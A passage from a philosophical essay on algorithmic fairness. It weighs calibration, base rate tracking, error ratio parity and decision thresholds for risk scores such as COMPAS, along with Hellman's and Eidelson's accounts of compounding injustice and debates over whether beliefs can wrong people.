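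The example is therefore as much evidence against predictive parity for yes-or-no predictions as against equal error rates. Hedden and Hellman agree on this point. The rooms also differ on Hellman's measure, the ratio of the two error rates, but she treats such a difference only as a warning sign, and Hedden accepts that it may be one.

Hedden admits that rooms differ greatly from races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B for being there, and being there doesn't affect their coins. He replies that a single case can show that a criterion is not *necessary* for fairness. The Stanford entry notes that other scholars doubt whether such artificial groups can stand in for real ones. Someone could hold, for instance, that fairness requires predictive parity only between groups with a history of injustice between them. The coin case would not be a counterexample to that view. But real groups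 can also differ in how many clear-cut cases they contain, and a defender of this view would have to explain why a gap with this innocent cause is unfair when the groups are races.

### The argument for calibration

The coin example does not support calibration as a requirement of fairness. An algorithm that reports everyone's true chances is bound to be calibrated, so the example could not have counted against calibration. Hedden supports the requirement with a separate argument about evidence. If a score of .6 goes with a 60 percent chance in one group and a 40 percent chance in another, the same score is different evidence depending on the person's group. He writes that this "seems to amount to treating individuals differently in virtue of their differing group membership".

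In a footnote, he suggests that fairness may require only Chouldechova's weaker version of calibration. The further requirement that the chance of the predicted outcome equal the score would then concern only accuracy.

Another footnote gives an example of a calibration failure in which the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a .1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a .3 chance. A forecaster who ignores the rooms has to give everyone the same score. If the rooms are equally full, the best score is .2, which is too high for room A and too low for room B. To achieve calibration, she has to use people's rooms. Many people think that fairness forbids using race or sex in this way. Hedden allows that this may be a genuine dilemma, but if one of the two requirements must be given up, he is inclined to drop the ban on using group membership.

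The example also shows how poor calibration can lead to bad treatment. Suppose an official acts against anyone whose chance of heads is above .15. If she relies on the score of .2, she will act against everyone, including the people in room A, whose real chance is below her threshold. Robert Long, whom Lily Hu quotes in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), compares relying on miscalibrated scores to using the wrong decision thresholds, which exposes people to unequal treatment. This risk of unequal treatment is perhaps the best reason to think calibration matters to fairness.

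Hellman could accept all of this and still say that the unfairness lies in what the official does. Who gains or loses also depends on the threshold. If the official acted only on scores above .25, then with the same score she would act against nobody, and the people in room B would escape although their real chance is .3. *Is calibration a fairness requirement* (Loi and Heitz 2022) likewise describes one case where unequal calibration is unfair and another where it is not. It bases both judgments on how the quality of the scores affects the interests of people in each group.

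Lippert-Rasmussen raises a different doubt in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, which sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- A lack of calibration is not unfair bias in job markets.
- It is unfair bias in criminal sentencing.
- Job markets and sentencing do not differ in this respect.

Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that our views about algorithms should be consistent with our views about ordinary discrimination in hiring, but is less sure which claim to give up. Those who think calibration is necessary for fairness must reject the first claim and therefore criticise employers for something that few people now count as discrimination.

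### Eva's base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva links fairness to accuracy in a different way. He proposed a criterion called *base rate tracking* in 2022 and restates it in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024). It requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The idea is that an algorithm should neither exaggerate nor hide real differences between groups. For example, Eva thinks an algorithm would be plainly unfair to women if it predicted similar reoffending rates for women and men when women reoffended much less often.

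Base rate tracking detects a fault that weak calibration misses. Suppose everyone in one group gets a score of .2 and everyone in another gets .8, although 45 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second reoffend. These scores satisfy weak calibration, which compares only people with the same score, because the two groups have no scores in common. They violate base rate tracking because the groups' scores differ by .6 while their rates of reoffending differ by only .1. Crespo, Rando and colleagues, in *Reevaluating COMPAS*, found that COMPAS satisfies weak calibration but departs from base rate tracking.

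Full calibration is more demanding. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that full calibration implies base rate tracking, because the average of a group's calibrated scores is its base rate. Hedden's two rooms therefore pass Eva's test, with an average score and a base rate of .5 in each.

A case of Eva's, which Hu describes in her paper, shows that the reverse does not hold. An algorithm scores car drivers by their credit rating alone, and the four groups are the same size.

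| Drivers | Real risk | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young drivers who score 5 percent have a higher real risk than old drivers with the same score, while young drivers who score 10 percent have a lower real risk than old drivers with that score, so the scores are not calibrated by age even in the weak sense. But the two age groups have the same average risk, 3.75 percent, and the same average score, 7.5 percent. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both groups because its errors about old drivers cancel out.

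Hu disagrees. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a more dangerous young driver. In her view, it does little to make up for this that old drivers with *bad* credit get better scores than they should. She also thinks the algorithm is unfair to young drivers, because it sorts them by a trait that has nothing to do with their risk.

The Stanford entry objects to Eva that fairness sometimes requires us to ignore real differences in risk, as when an airport screens every passenger's bags. But screening is an action, and an airport could estimate each passenger's risk accurately and still decide to screen everyone. The objection therefore counts against Eva only if the same standard of fairness applies to scores and decisions, and Hellman denies that it does.

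If Eva is right that base rate tracking is necessary for fairness, Hellman has not removed the conflict within fairness, at least for people who also think that fairness requires equal error rates. Stewart and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy base rate tracking and a form of error rate balance together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Let μ be a group's base rate, let x be the average score of its members who lack the trait, and let z be the average amount by which the scores of those who have it fall short of 1. Then:

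average score − base rate = x − μ(x + z)

Base rate tracking makes the left side the same for both groups, and balanced errors do the same for x and for z. So μ must also be the same for both groups, unless x + z is zero, which means that every score is exactly right.

### Hu on what a score means

Hu disputes a common defense of calibration, that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. She argues that this holds only for someone who belongs to one group, and everybody belongs to many. Her example is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8 from an algorithm that is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Among people who score 8, the predicted outcome occurs for 80 percent of white people, 80 percent of 20-year-olds, 67.5 percent of women, and 70 percent of 20-year-old white women.

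A person belongs to many groups in which the predicted outcome has different frequencies, and it is unclear which group's frequency gives the probability for her. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right way to group people, and Hu thinks that people who rely on calibration assume that it is without arguing for it.

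Requiring calibration for every group does not solve the problem either. If an algorithm makes any mistakes, the people it is wrong about form a group for which it is not calibrated. Computer scientists can calibrate scores across many overlapping groups at once, and Hu accepts that this may make predictions more accurate. But it would guarantee that scores mean the same for everyone only if the groups covered included the right one for each person. If we knew the right group for each person, we could look up how often the outcome occurs in that group and would not need the guarantee.

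This weakens both arguments, but Hedden's more than Hellman's. Hedden says that miscalibrated scores treat people differently because of their group. Hu asks which group that would be if a decision-maker looks only at the score, since the person scored may be black, male and 35. The forecaster with the unlabelled coins gives everyone the same score and ignores rooms, so it is odd to say she treats anyone differently because of their room.

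Hellman also writes that equal accuracy makes a score mean the same thing for each group, and Hu quotes her as an example of this way of talking. But Hellman needs only a weaker claim about evidence. If a doctor knows only that a patient tested positive, and positive results are equally accurate for Greens and Blues, learning the patient's colour would not change her confidence in the result.

Even the modest claim holds only if the doctor knows little else. In Hu's example, calibration by race makes race irrelevant to someone who knows only that a person scored 8. Race matters again to someone who also knows the person's sex, because 70 percent of black women with that score have the outcome, compared with 65 percent of white women. A judge always knows more about a defendant than the score, so she may learn less from parity between races about how confident to be than Hellman suggests.

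### Whether scoring someone is a way of treating them

Hellman and Hedden agree that predictions differ from decisions, and neither thinks that unequal predictive values are enough to make a test unfair. They disagree about whether a prediction can be unfair before anyone uses it. In the case of the unlabelled coins, suppose the forecaster writes .2 beside every name and locks the list in a drawer. Hedden holds that any requirements fairness places on risk scores apply whether or not anybody uses them. If calibration is one of those requirements, the people on the list already have a complaint, because giving someone a score is a way of treating them. On Hellman's view, the list is poor evidence about both rooms, but nobody has yet treated anyone well or badly. That could change if someone uses the list to make a decision.

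## What fairness asks of decisions

Hellman agrees that an official who uses a list of scores to decide whom to detain can treat the people on it unfairly. In Hellman's view, fairness requires the official to weigh false positives against false negatives in the same way for each group. If the official thinks it very bad to jail a white defendant who would have stayed out of trouble, she must think it just as bad to jail a black defendant who would have done the same. Other people can't easily tell whether she does, because the number of mistakes of each kind also depends on which defendants come before her.

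### Two ways to state a rule

Hellman is concerned with *comparative fairness*, which means fairness to one person or group judged by how others fare. Someone jailed on flimsy evidence has a complaint even if the court does the same to everyone, but that complaint is not comparative, and she sets it aside. She compares only people scored by an algorithm, and only as members of legally protected groups, such as races. She contrasts her position with that of Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, who think everyone should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction.

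Anyone who designs a predictive tool has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. At an airport, searching a harmless traveller takes some time and intrudes on their privacy, while missing a terrorist may lead to deaths, so the designers will accept many false alarms. They might even have the tool flag every passenger, though Hellman remarks that they would hardly need an algorithm for that. Criminal courts, by contrast, treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one.

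Hellman thinks we can state such a policy in two forms. A confidence rule, such as the decision threshold, requires people to act once they are confident enough that someone has the trait. A ratio rule requires them to act so as to keep the two kinds of error in a certain proportion, such as Blackstone's ten guilty people freed for every innocent person convicted.

Hellman then returns to Sue the juror. Suppose the law required Sue to convict a white defendant only if his guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but to convict a black defendant if his guilt was merely more likely than not. Nobody would doubt that this was *disparate treatment*, the American legal term for treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Hellman argues that it is disparate treatment under either description.

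Suppose that 100 white and 100 black defendants come to trial, and that the evidence supports a credence of .75 in each defendant's guilt. Juries would acquit all the white defendants, freeing 75 guilty people and convicting no innocent ones. They would convict all the black defendants, including 25 who are innocent. We could describe this injustice either as the law requiring less confidence to convict a black defendant, or as the law letting guilty white people go to protect innocent ones without doing the same for black people.

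Hellman's own measure, *error ratio parity*, is based on this idea. A test has error ratio parity when its false positive rate divided by its false negative rate is the same for each group. On ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS is 1.6 (44.9/28.0) for black defendants and 0.5 (23.5/47.7) for white defendants. It looks as if the designers worried more about releasing a dangerous black defendant than about jailing a harmless one, and the reverse for white defendants. Hellman calls this treating "blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen", and she thinks it explains why ProPublica's story caused such anger.

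### Why unequal ratios do not prove unequal weighing

Hellman adds that this appearance is misleading, because the pattern of outcomes depends on the people who come before the court as well as on the rule it follows. Suppose the police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street. We would hope that the courts released nearly all of them. If the police instead arrested only people against whom they had strong evidence, we would expect far fewer releases under the same standard of proof.

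In a hypothetical example that is not Hellman's, an official has calibrated risk scores for two groups of 100 people. She thinks detaining someone who would not reoffend is as bad as releasing someone who would, so she detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above .5 and releases everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk .8, all detained | 50 (40 would reoffend) | 20 (16 would reoffend) |
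| People at risk .2, all released | 50 (10 reoffend) | 80 (16 reoffend) |
| Base rate | 50/100 = .50 | 32/100 = .32 |
| Positive predictive value | 40/50 = .80 | 16/20 = .80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = .20 | 4/68 = .06 |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = .20 | 16/32 = .50 |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 1 | .12 |

The official applies the same threshold to everyone and gives each error the same weight no matter who suffers it. Yet the ratio is more than eight times as high in group A as in group B, entirely because more people in group A are at high risk. The gap in the COMPAS figures is only about threefold, so a gap of that size could arise even if nobody weighed the errors differently. The ratios can also differ when the base rates are equal, as in Hedden's example of two rooms of coins.

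Hellman argues that the two forms of rule are not equivalent, because a ratio such as Blackstone's applies to people against whom we have the same amount of evidence, whereas a table of errors mixes people who have more evidence against them with people who have less. Suppose a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, and eleven defendants are right on the threshold for conviction, each with a 10/11 chance of being guilty. If ten are in fact guilty, a court that convicts all eleven convicts one innocent person, and a court that acquits them all frees ten guilty ones, so the two courts do equally badly. Blackstone's ratio is therefore the number of false acquittals a court would accept to avoid one false conviction in borderline cases, not the ratio of its errors overall.

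Equal ratios can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the official wants group A to have the same ratio as group B, so she releases 30 of the 50 people in group A whose risk is .8, picked at random. If 24 of those 30 reoffend, the error rates in group A become .08 and .68, and the ratio falls to .12. The ratios now match, but she is releasing people from group A while detaining people from group B who are just as dangerous, which is the kind of unequal treatment that comparing error ratios was supposed to reveal.

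This is why Hellman calls a difference in ratios only "suggestive" of unfairness. The difference is indirect evidence of whether decision-makers strike the same balance for each group. If officials publish their cut-off and the scores are calibrated, we can check the balance directly, and the ratio adds little. The ratio may be more useful when judges decide case by case and nobody knows their thresholds, but we would still have to allow for differences between the groups before drawing a conclusion.

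### Long's case for looking at thresholds

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues for the stronger conclusion that equality of false positive rates "does not track anything about fairness", and he thinks similar arguments apply to false negative rates.

Long's main example is a caving trip that is too dangerous for people over six feet tall. The organisers don't know anyone's height, so they estimate it from stride length. A man or woman with a stride of 160 has an 80 percent chance of being too tall, and the organisers exclude everyone with a stride of at least 160. In Long's illustrative figures, they wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who are short enough to go (50 percent) and 20 of the 100 women who are short enough (20 percent). These rates differ only because men are taller on average. The organisers don't overestimate men's heights, and they apply the same cut-off to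 both sexes.

The organisers could equalise the false positive rates only by using a lower cut-off for women than for men. They would then turn away some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall. Long points out that when base rates differ and the predictor is calibrated, demanding equal false positive rates means demanding different thresholds for different groups. People who make this demand should be ready to defend those thresholds.

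He also imagines officials who use COMPAS scores to give money to the people at highest risk of arrest. A false positive is then someone who gets the money but would not have been arrested again. Black defendants would still have the higher false positive rate, and to equalise the rates, officials would have to set a much higher bar for black defendants than for white ones. It is hard to see how fairness could require this.

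A defender of equal error rates could reply that they matter only when the error harms the person it concerns. This amendment seems sensible and fits Hellman's view that fairness depends on what people do with a score. She endorses the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's proposal that courts respond to a high score with support and opportunities instead of jail. The scores and their error rates would stay the same, but Hellman thinks the higher false positive rate for black defendants would trouble us much less. She sees the obstacles to this proposal as practical and political.

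Long argues that any procedure that relies on predictions exposes people to a risk of mistaken decisions, and that a fair procedure sets its decision thresholds to give proper weight to the interests of the people at risk. He thinks that once the thresholds are right, calibration is necessary for fairness, while equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient. Long and Hellman therefore agree that fairness is largely about how decision-makers weigh errors, but they disagree about calibration and about whether a gap in error rates is worth noticing.

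Another disagreement may be about what it means to weigh errors "in the same way". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long later argued that where an error harms one group more than another, fairness requires a different threshold for each. Setting bail too high, for instance, may do more damage to people from a disadvantaged group. Suppose that needless detention does twice as much harm to members of that group as to other people, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their jobs. Suppose also that releasing someone who reoffends always does as much harm as needlessly detaining someone outside the group. By the threshold formula, the official should detain members of the disadvantaged group only if their risk is above 2/3, and others if it is above 1/2. If two men each had a risk of .6, she would release the one from the disadvantaged group and detain the other.

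This official gives equal weight to equal amounts of harm, but she applies different confidence rules to different groups, which Hellman describes as plain disparate treatment when the groups are races. Hellman concludes elsewhere that American law does not allow an algorithm to use a different cut-off for each race. Hellman's argument assumes that mistakes do equal harm across groups. She finds the COMPAS figures worrying partly because the contexts are "otherwise" the same, with a risk in releasing a dangerous person and a harm in detaining a peaceful one. If the harms differ, "the same balance" could mean the same threshold or the same concern for each unit of harm, and these conflict. Officials could avoid part of the problem by asking how much detention would harm each defendant, whatever his race. They would then need separate thresholds for races only if they could learn something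 about that harm from race that they could not find out about the individual.

### Equal care and unequal evidence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King hold that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each of the groups she scores. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, they take this as evidence that she does not, unless the difference has another explanation.

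This account explains why anyone would look at a ratio. If a teacher readily fails well-prepared boys but hardly ever fails well-prepared girls, and passes many girls who know little, we start to wonder whether she minds being wrong about a boy as much as being wrong about a girl. But the official with groups A and B cares equally about everyone, and her ratios still differ, which she can explain by showing her scores and her threshold. Babic and Johnson King's position is thus close to Hellman's in treating the ratio as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how often an innocent explanation is available, and one often will be where base rates differ.

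David Gray Grant defends a more demanding requirement, error rate balance, also known in technical papers as "equalized odds". One of his central ideas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is what he calls *evidentiary unfairness*. Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Living in a poor neighbourhood, for example, predicts both reoffending and failing to repay a loan. A poor person who would repay therefore has trouble showing that she differs from others in her position.

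In the example of groups A and B, one in five people in group A who would stay out of trouble has a score of .8, compared with one in seventeen such people in group B. The official treats people alike when the evidence about them is alike, but Grant is concerned that the evidence is more often misleading about law-abiding members of group A. This is a real disadvantage, and using the same threshold for both groups does not remove it.

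It is less clear that the official should respond by equalising the error rates. Suppose she lowers the false positive rate in group A by releasing some of the people there with a score of .8. She can't tell from the evidence which of them would not reoffend, so four in five of the people she releases will. She could also raise the rate in group B by detaining some people with a score of .2, but four in five of them would not have reoffended, and detaining them would help nobody in group A. Grant's idea seems to give her a stronger reason to look for better evidence about group A, or to make mistakes less damaging, than to treat people of equal risk differently. But someone who thinks that the disadvantaged should not have to bear the burden of weak evidence about them will accept some extra errors to prevent that.

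### Checking the data and compounding an injustice

Hellman keeps the measure even though a gap in error ratios can arise without unequal weighing. She argues that the ratios show how differences in base rates affect real people, and that this gives us reasons to ask where those differences come from.

The data behind a prediction may be wrong, as arrest records are when the police treat black and white offenders differently. Better data costs money, so someone has to decide when it is worth paying for. Hellman argues that a large gap between groups' error ratios should count in favour of paying, especially when it affects a group that has suffered discrimination. For such groups, she argues, the stakes are higher and the records are more likely to be inaccurate. However, the ratios are usually calculated from the same records, so they can prompt an investigation but cannot replace one.

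The other reason applies even when the data is accurate. Suppose that prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend than other prisoners, and that a parole board counts a history of abuse against an applicant. The applicant is more dangerous because somebody wronged him, and the board keeps him in prison because of that wrong. Hellman calls this *compounding injustice*. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2017) gives this example and argues for a general duty not to compound injustice. She gives a parallel case about race. If black students left school early because their schools were worse, and an algorithm uses education to predict reoffending, officials may use one unfairness to justify another.

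The fullest statement of the idea is in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2020). A person or institution compounds an injustice when two things are true. It takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as its reason for acting, and its action adds to the harm that the injustice did. She illustrates the definition with two cases:

- Amy's partner has abused her, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that charges Amy more because of the abuse adds a financial injury to the physical one.
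- Aliyah went to a bad school because the state divided its resources unjustly. An employer turns her down because she lacks skills. The employer's reason is the effect of the injustice and not the injustice itself, but Hellman thinks it still bears some responsibility, since it chose its hiring criteria knowing that schools are unequal.

Avoiding one tainted trait may not help much. Hellman imagines a lender who wants to stop relying on income because employers have discriminated against black applicants such as Darnell. An algorithm identifies credit history, health and marital status as replacements. But Darnell's low pay may have damaged his credit and his chances of marrying, and the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health. If so, the lender would still be turning him down because of what others did to him.

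Hellman thinks that if an action would compound an injustice, that is a moral reason against it, but one that other reasons can outweigh. For example, someone may leave a violent partner even if he is violent because others abused him, though Hellman thinks his history still counts in favour of giving him time to get help. In Amy's case, she believes the reason is strong enough to rule out the higher price, and she suggests a law that binds all insurers, so that those who act well do not lose customers to the rest. In hiring and lending, she allows that the reason may change the decision only for applicants who narrowly miss the standard.

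Her account of compounding injustice can conflict with her account of error ratios. Suppose two men apply for parole, each with a .6 chance of reoffending, but one man's risk is that high only because he was abused as a child. If the board allows for the abuse, it treats two equally risky people differently. Hellman can say that her demand for equal error ratios applies to groups such as races, and that the duty not to compound injustice is a separate reason the board must weigh. But if many more applicants from one race have suffered injustice, allowing for it will often make the error ratios unequal between the races. Hellman doesn't say how to settle such conflicts.

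Error ratios are also a poor way to find compounded injustice. If the abused prisoner does reoffend, the board's prediction was a true positive and isn't counted as an error, though on Hellman's account the board has still compounded a wrong. A gap in base rates would raise the same suspicion more directly. Error ratios also show who is harmed when the predictions are wrong, which may well persuade people to investigate, but this isn't separate evidence that an injustice caused the gap.

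The same limits explain why Hellman is more suspicious of some gaps than others. A difference in disease rates between two imaginary groups, the Greens and the Blues, gives no reason to think anyone has wronged the Greens. Given American history, a difference in recorded crime between black and white people does give reason to think someone has wronged black people. She leaves open whether a gap that disadvantages a historically privileged group, such as men, deserves the same attention.

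### Eidelson on patterns of inequality

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, starts from the same puzzle. Some of the gap between groups in algorithmic predictions comes from distorted data, but some must come from real differences in people's prospects, because a disadvantage with no effects would not be a disadvantage. Eidelson asks why accurate predictions of these differences should trouble us.

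Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, answers that inequality does special damage when it follows the lines of race or sex. He calls this *patterned inequality* and describes three ways in which it does harm:

- If race goes with some quality that employers want, they will use race as a rough guide to it. Black workers who expect this have less reason to invest in their skills, and the stereotype confirms itself.
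- Where people live and make friends mostly within their own race, one person's bad luck reduces the opportunities of those around them.
- Where a group already carries a stigma, others see its hardships as normal or as its own fault. Eidelson contrasts the American response to crack cocaine in black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

Selecting people by merit tends to reproduce the pattern, since people who have had fewer opportunities will on average be less qualified. The objection would hold even if an employer knew for certain who would do the job best. Imperfect prediction makes the problem worse, because a candidate from a disadvantaged background who would excel usually has less in common with past top performers. She therefore looks like a riskier choice than she is, and an employer who picks the safest candidates will pass her over. This is close to Grant's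 point about evidence, but Eidelson is concerned with how such choices affect society, not with whether the rejected candidate has a personal complaint.

Unlike Hellman's objection, which concerns past injustice, Eidelson's concerns the future. He thinks the case for breaking up the present pattern would be just as strong if it had come about innocently. His objection also depends on how a decision actually affects the pattern. Suppose a bank relaxes its lending rules so that more black applicants can borrow, and many of the new borrowers go bankrupt. If that leaves the pattern worse than before, Eidelson's argument favours the old rules, even though they produced a larger racial gap in lending.

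Eidelson then argues that compounding injustice is not a separate wrong, and he tries to explain Hellman's examples in other ways. On his account, Amy's insurer makes life harder for someone who is already badly off through no fault of her own, and we should give extra weight to such people's interests whether another person or bad luck is to blame. (Hellman, discussing a prisoner whose father and brother are in jail, leaves open whether the state should avoid compounding misfortune too.) The insurer may also seem to accept domestic violence as an ordinary fact of business, and Eidelson thinks this appearance explains much of our remaining unease.

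To test this, Eidelson changes the parole case so that the board gives applicants a personality test that measures their tendency to violence. One applicant scores badly, and would have scored better if nobody had abused him as a child. But the board isn't interested in abuse, and the test would be just as useful in a world without any. Eidelson thinks the board owes this man only what it owes to anyone who is equally badly off, equally dangerous and equally responsible for his situation. He makes a similar change to Hellman's example of a shop that is struggling after a robbery. She says that a competitor who opens nearby compounds the wrong only if the robbery or the resulting difficulties are its reason for opening. Eidelson supposes that the competitor opens wherever there is unmet demand. The competitor is then acting on an effect of the robbery, but Eidelson doesn't think it owes the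 shop time to recover.

Hellman's employer is much like Eidelson's parole board. It would want skilled workers however good the schools were. Hellman thinks the employer is implicated in the injustice because it acts on one of its effects. Eidelson thinks it is not, because the injustice plays no part in the employer's reasons. The disagreement matters for algorithms. As Eidelson points out, a criminal record would probably predict reoffending even in a just society. If he is right, Hellman's principle does not apply to many of the traits that risk scores use.

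Hellman replied in *Personal Responsibility in an Unjust World* (2021). She agrees that patterned inequality does harm and that we have important reasons not to entrench it, but she denies that this fully explains our unease about algorithmic prediction. She holds that individuals and institutions also have a reason not to compound past wrongs. According to Eidelson, she still sees something wrong in acting on the effects of an injustice, whatever the action expresses, and suggests that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions about this. She invites readers to consult their own intuitions. Eidelson agrees, but asks readers to test the general principles as well as their reactions to single cases.

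The two accounts also explain different cases. Eidelson's explains what is wrong with a needless height requirement for prison guards, which excludes many women although nobody wronged them by making them short. Hellman accepts that this requirement does not compound an injustice. If child abuse were equally common in every social group, a parole board that counted an applicant's childhood abuse against him would not reinforce any pattern of race or sex, yet many people would still see something wrong in the policy. Eidelson can appeal to concern for the badly off and to what the policy expresses. Whether that is enough depends on whether it matters that someone *wronged* the applicant, beyond his having been unlucky. The two accounts are compatible, so one could accept both reasons and weigh them case by case.

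Both accounts locate the problem in decisions rather than beliefs, which supports Hellman's main distinction. But Eidelson does not think the problem is mainly one of fairness, at least in the ordinary sense of judging people's merits without favour, so he calls the emphasis on "algorithmic fairness" unfortunate. He thinks a decision can be seriously objectionable because of its effects on society even if it treats nobody unfairly.

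### Benefits to people the algorithm does not score

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that officials should judge a criminal justice algorithm by whether it does more good than harm to a racial minority as a whole, including people the algorithm never scores. Victims of violent crime are often the same race as the offender, so if officials detain more black defendants who would have committed violent crimes, many of the people they protect will be black. Huq cares most about whether the tool makes society more or less divided by race.

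Hellman answers with an example she calls "The Slacker Bump". She returns to the professor's exam and gives it the numbers from her disease test, with an A in place of a positive result and women in place of the Greens. An A is now about equally reliable for both sexes. But 22 of the 38 well-prepared men get a C, while 20 of the 34 unprepared women get an A. These results don't prove that the exam is unfair to men, but suppose that it is. Suppose also that men often compete with other men for jobs, and that many men who never took the exam have few skills. These men face less competition when skilled men get bad grades. Hellman thinks it is obvious that this benefit does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. In the same way, she argues, benefits to other black people cannot make up for unfairness to the black defendants whom COMPAS scores.

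Hellman's example shows that the unfairness remains, but it is not a close parallel to Huq's case. The unskilled men gain only because the exam gives skilled men the wrong grade. Potential victims of crime gain when officials correctly detain someone who would have attacked them, but not when officials detain a harmless person. Safety from violence is also a more serious interest than an easier search for work. Huq could agree with Hellman about the exam and still hold that the benefits to black residents sometimes justify using a risk score.

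Hellman accepts that benefits to others matter morally, so her view allows that a policy can be unfair to some people and still be the best one available. But she denies that the benefits cancel the unfairness. If officials are more willing to risk jailing a harmless black defendant than a harmless white one, the black defendant can object to that even if his neighbourhood is safer as a result.

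## Whether a belief can be unfair to the person it is about

Nearly all the complaints so far concern what officials do with a prediction. They include those of the black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly labelled high risk and the abused prisoner whose parole board held his childhood against him. Hellman thinks this is typical, because fairness usually governs action. Her premise is hardest to defend when someone draws a conclusion about a stranger from accurate statistics about race and seems to wrong the stranger just by believing it.

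### Franklin at the Cosmos Club

The historian John Hope Franklin belonged to the exclusive Cosmos Club in Washington and gave a party there to celebrate receiving the Presidential Medal of Freedom. As he walked through the building, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin suggested that she try one of the attendants, all of whom wore uniforms. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner quotes his account and adds that almost all the attendants but few of the members were black.

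The philosopher Tamar Gendler brought the case into the debate in 2011, arguing that the woman's belief may have fitted her evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose 50 black men are in the club on a typical evening and 45 of them work there. A guest who knows only this should be 90 percent confident that a black man she sees there is on the staff. Yet Franklin surely had reason to feel insulted.

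Hellman's distinction suggests that the insult lay in what the woman did. Ordering a fellow guest to fetch a coat is a serious affront, while looking for a uniform takes a few seconds. If the affront is fifty times as bad as the delay, her decision threshold is 50/51, or about .98, so a confidence of .9 is too low. Without criticising her belief, we can say that she wronged Franklin by giving him the order.

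Suppose the woman at the Cosmos Club had thought the same thing but said nothing and fetched the coat herself. Some philosophers would say she still wronged him. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, doubt this and offer a case meant to separate the belief from the bad behaviour. Sally, a union organiser, visits a club where nearly everyone of her own marginalised ethnicity is on the staff. She sees Jim, who shares her ethnicity, assumes he works there and introduces herself, hoping to promote the union. Jim is in fact a member and an eminent scholar. Sally has reasoned from the same kind of statistics as the woman at the Cosmos Club, but it is far from clear that she has wronged Jim.

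The case is good evidence that the order did most of the harm to Franklin, but weaker evidence that the belief did no harm, since Sally's friendliness and shared background may make up for a small slight that would otherwise be noticeable.

### Five responses, and where Hellman stands

In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, the philosopher Rima Basu treats such cases as an apparent conflict between accuracy and fairness and lays out the possible responses.

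Gendler responds that the conflict is a genuine dilemma. In a society organised by race, we can ignore some of what we know about how groups differ, which makes us less accurate, or we can use it and treat people unfairly. Either way we fail at something we ought to do. Basu reports Jennifer Saul's worry that this response makes opponents of racism look irrational and so helps people who already accuse them of refusing to face facts.

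Pluralists agree that there are two oughts, but see nothing tragic about it. On their view, the woman epistemically ought to believe that Franklin is on the staff and morally ought not to, and there is no further fact about what she ought to do. Basu objects that this seems wrong when one ought matters far more than the other. If a child is drowning, you may have a self-interested reason to keep your clothes dry, but you simply ought to save the child.

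One could instead rank the two oughts, but this requires explaining why one outranks the other. That is especially hard for someone who ranks the evidential ought higher. Mark Nelson has argued that evidence never obliges us to believe anything. If evidence for p obliged us to believe p, it would also oblige us to believe "p or q", "p or q or r", and so on without end. On his view, the woman would have broken no epistemic rule by forming no belief about Franklin's job.

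Another possibility is an "all things considered" ought, the kind a wise adviser would have in mind after weighing everything. Basu gives two reasons to doubt that there is one. The first is that moral and epistemic reasons may have no common scale, just as there may be none for ranking colleges by both their class sizes and their sports teams. The second is David Copp's argument that if some standard is supreme, something must make it so. The standard can't make itself supreme, because every standard is supported by its own criteria. But if a different standard makes it supreme, that other standard has more authority.

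Basu prefers *moral encroachment*, the view that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence it needs to be justified. On this view, accuracy and fairness don't conflict. The belief that a black man is a servant is morally risky, so it needs more evidence than most beliefs do, and the woman didn't have enough.

Hellman is closest to the pluralists, since she accepts two kinds of ought and does not rank them. But pluralists apply both to a single belief, whereas she applies one to beliefs and the other to actions. A guest can follow both the instruction "be 90 percent confident that he works here" and the instruction "don't hand him your coat check", so Hellman needs neither a ranking nor a supreme standard. If morality also makes demands on the belief, Hellman loses this advantage and faces the same choice as the others in Basu's classification.

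### How a belief might wrong someone

Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, argue that one person can morally wrong another by what she believes about him. They call this *doxastic wronging* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). The wrong is done to him in particular and lies in the content of the belief, in addition to any wrong in what she did before forming it or does because of it. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, distinguishes doxastic wronging, which concerns the part that beliefs play in our relationships, from moral encroachment, which concerns when beliefs are justified.

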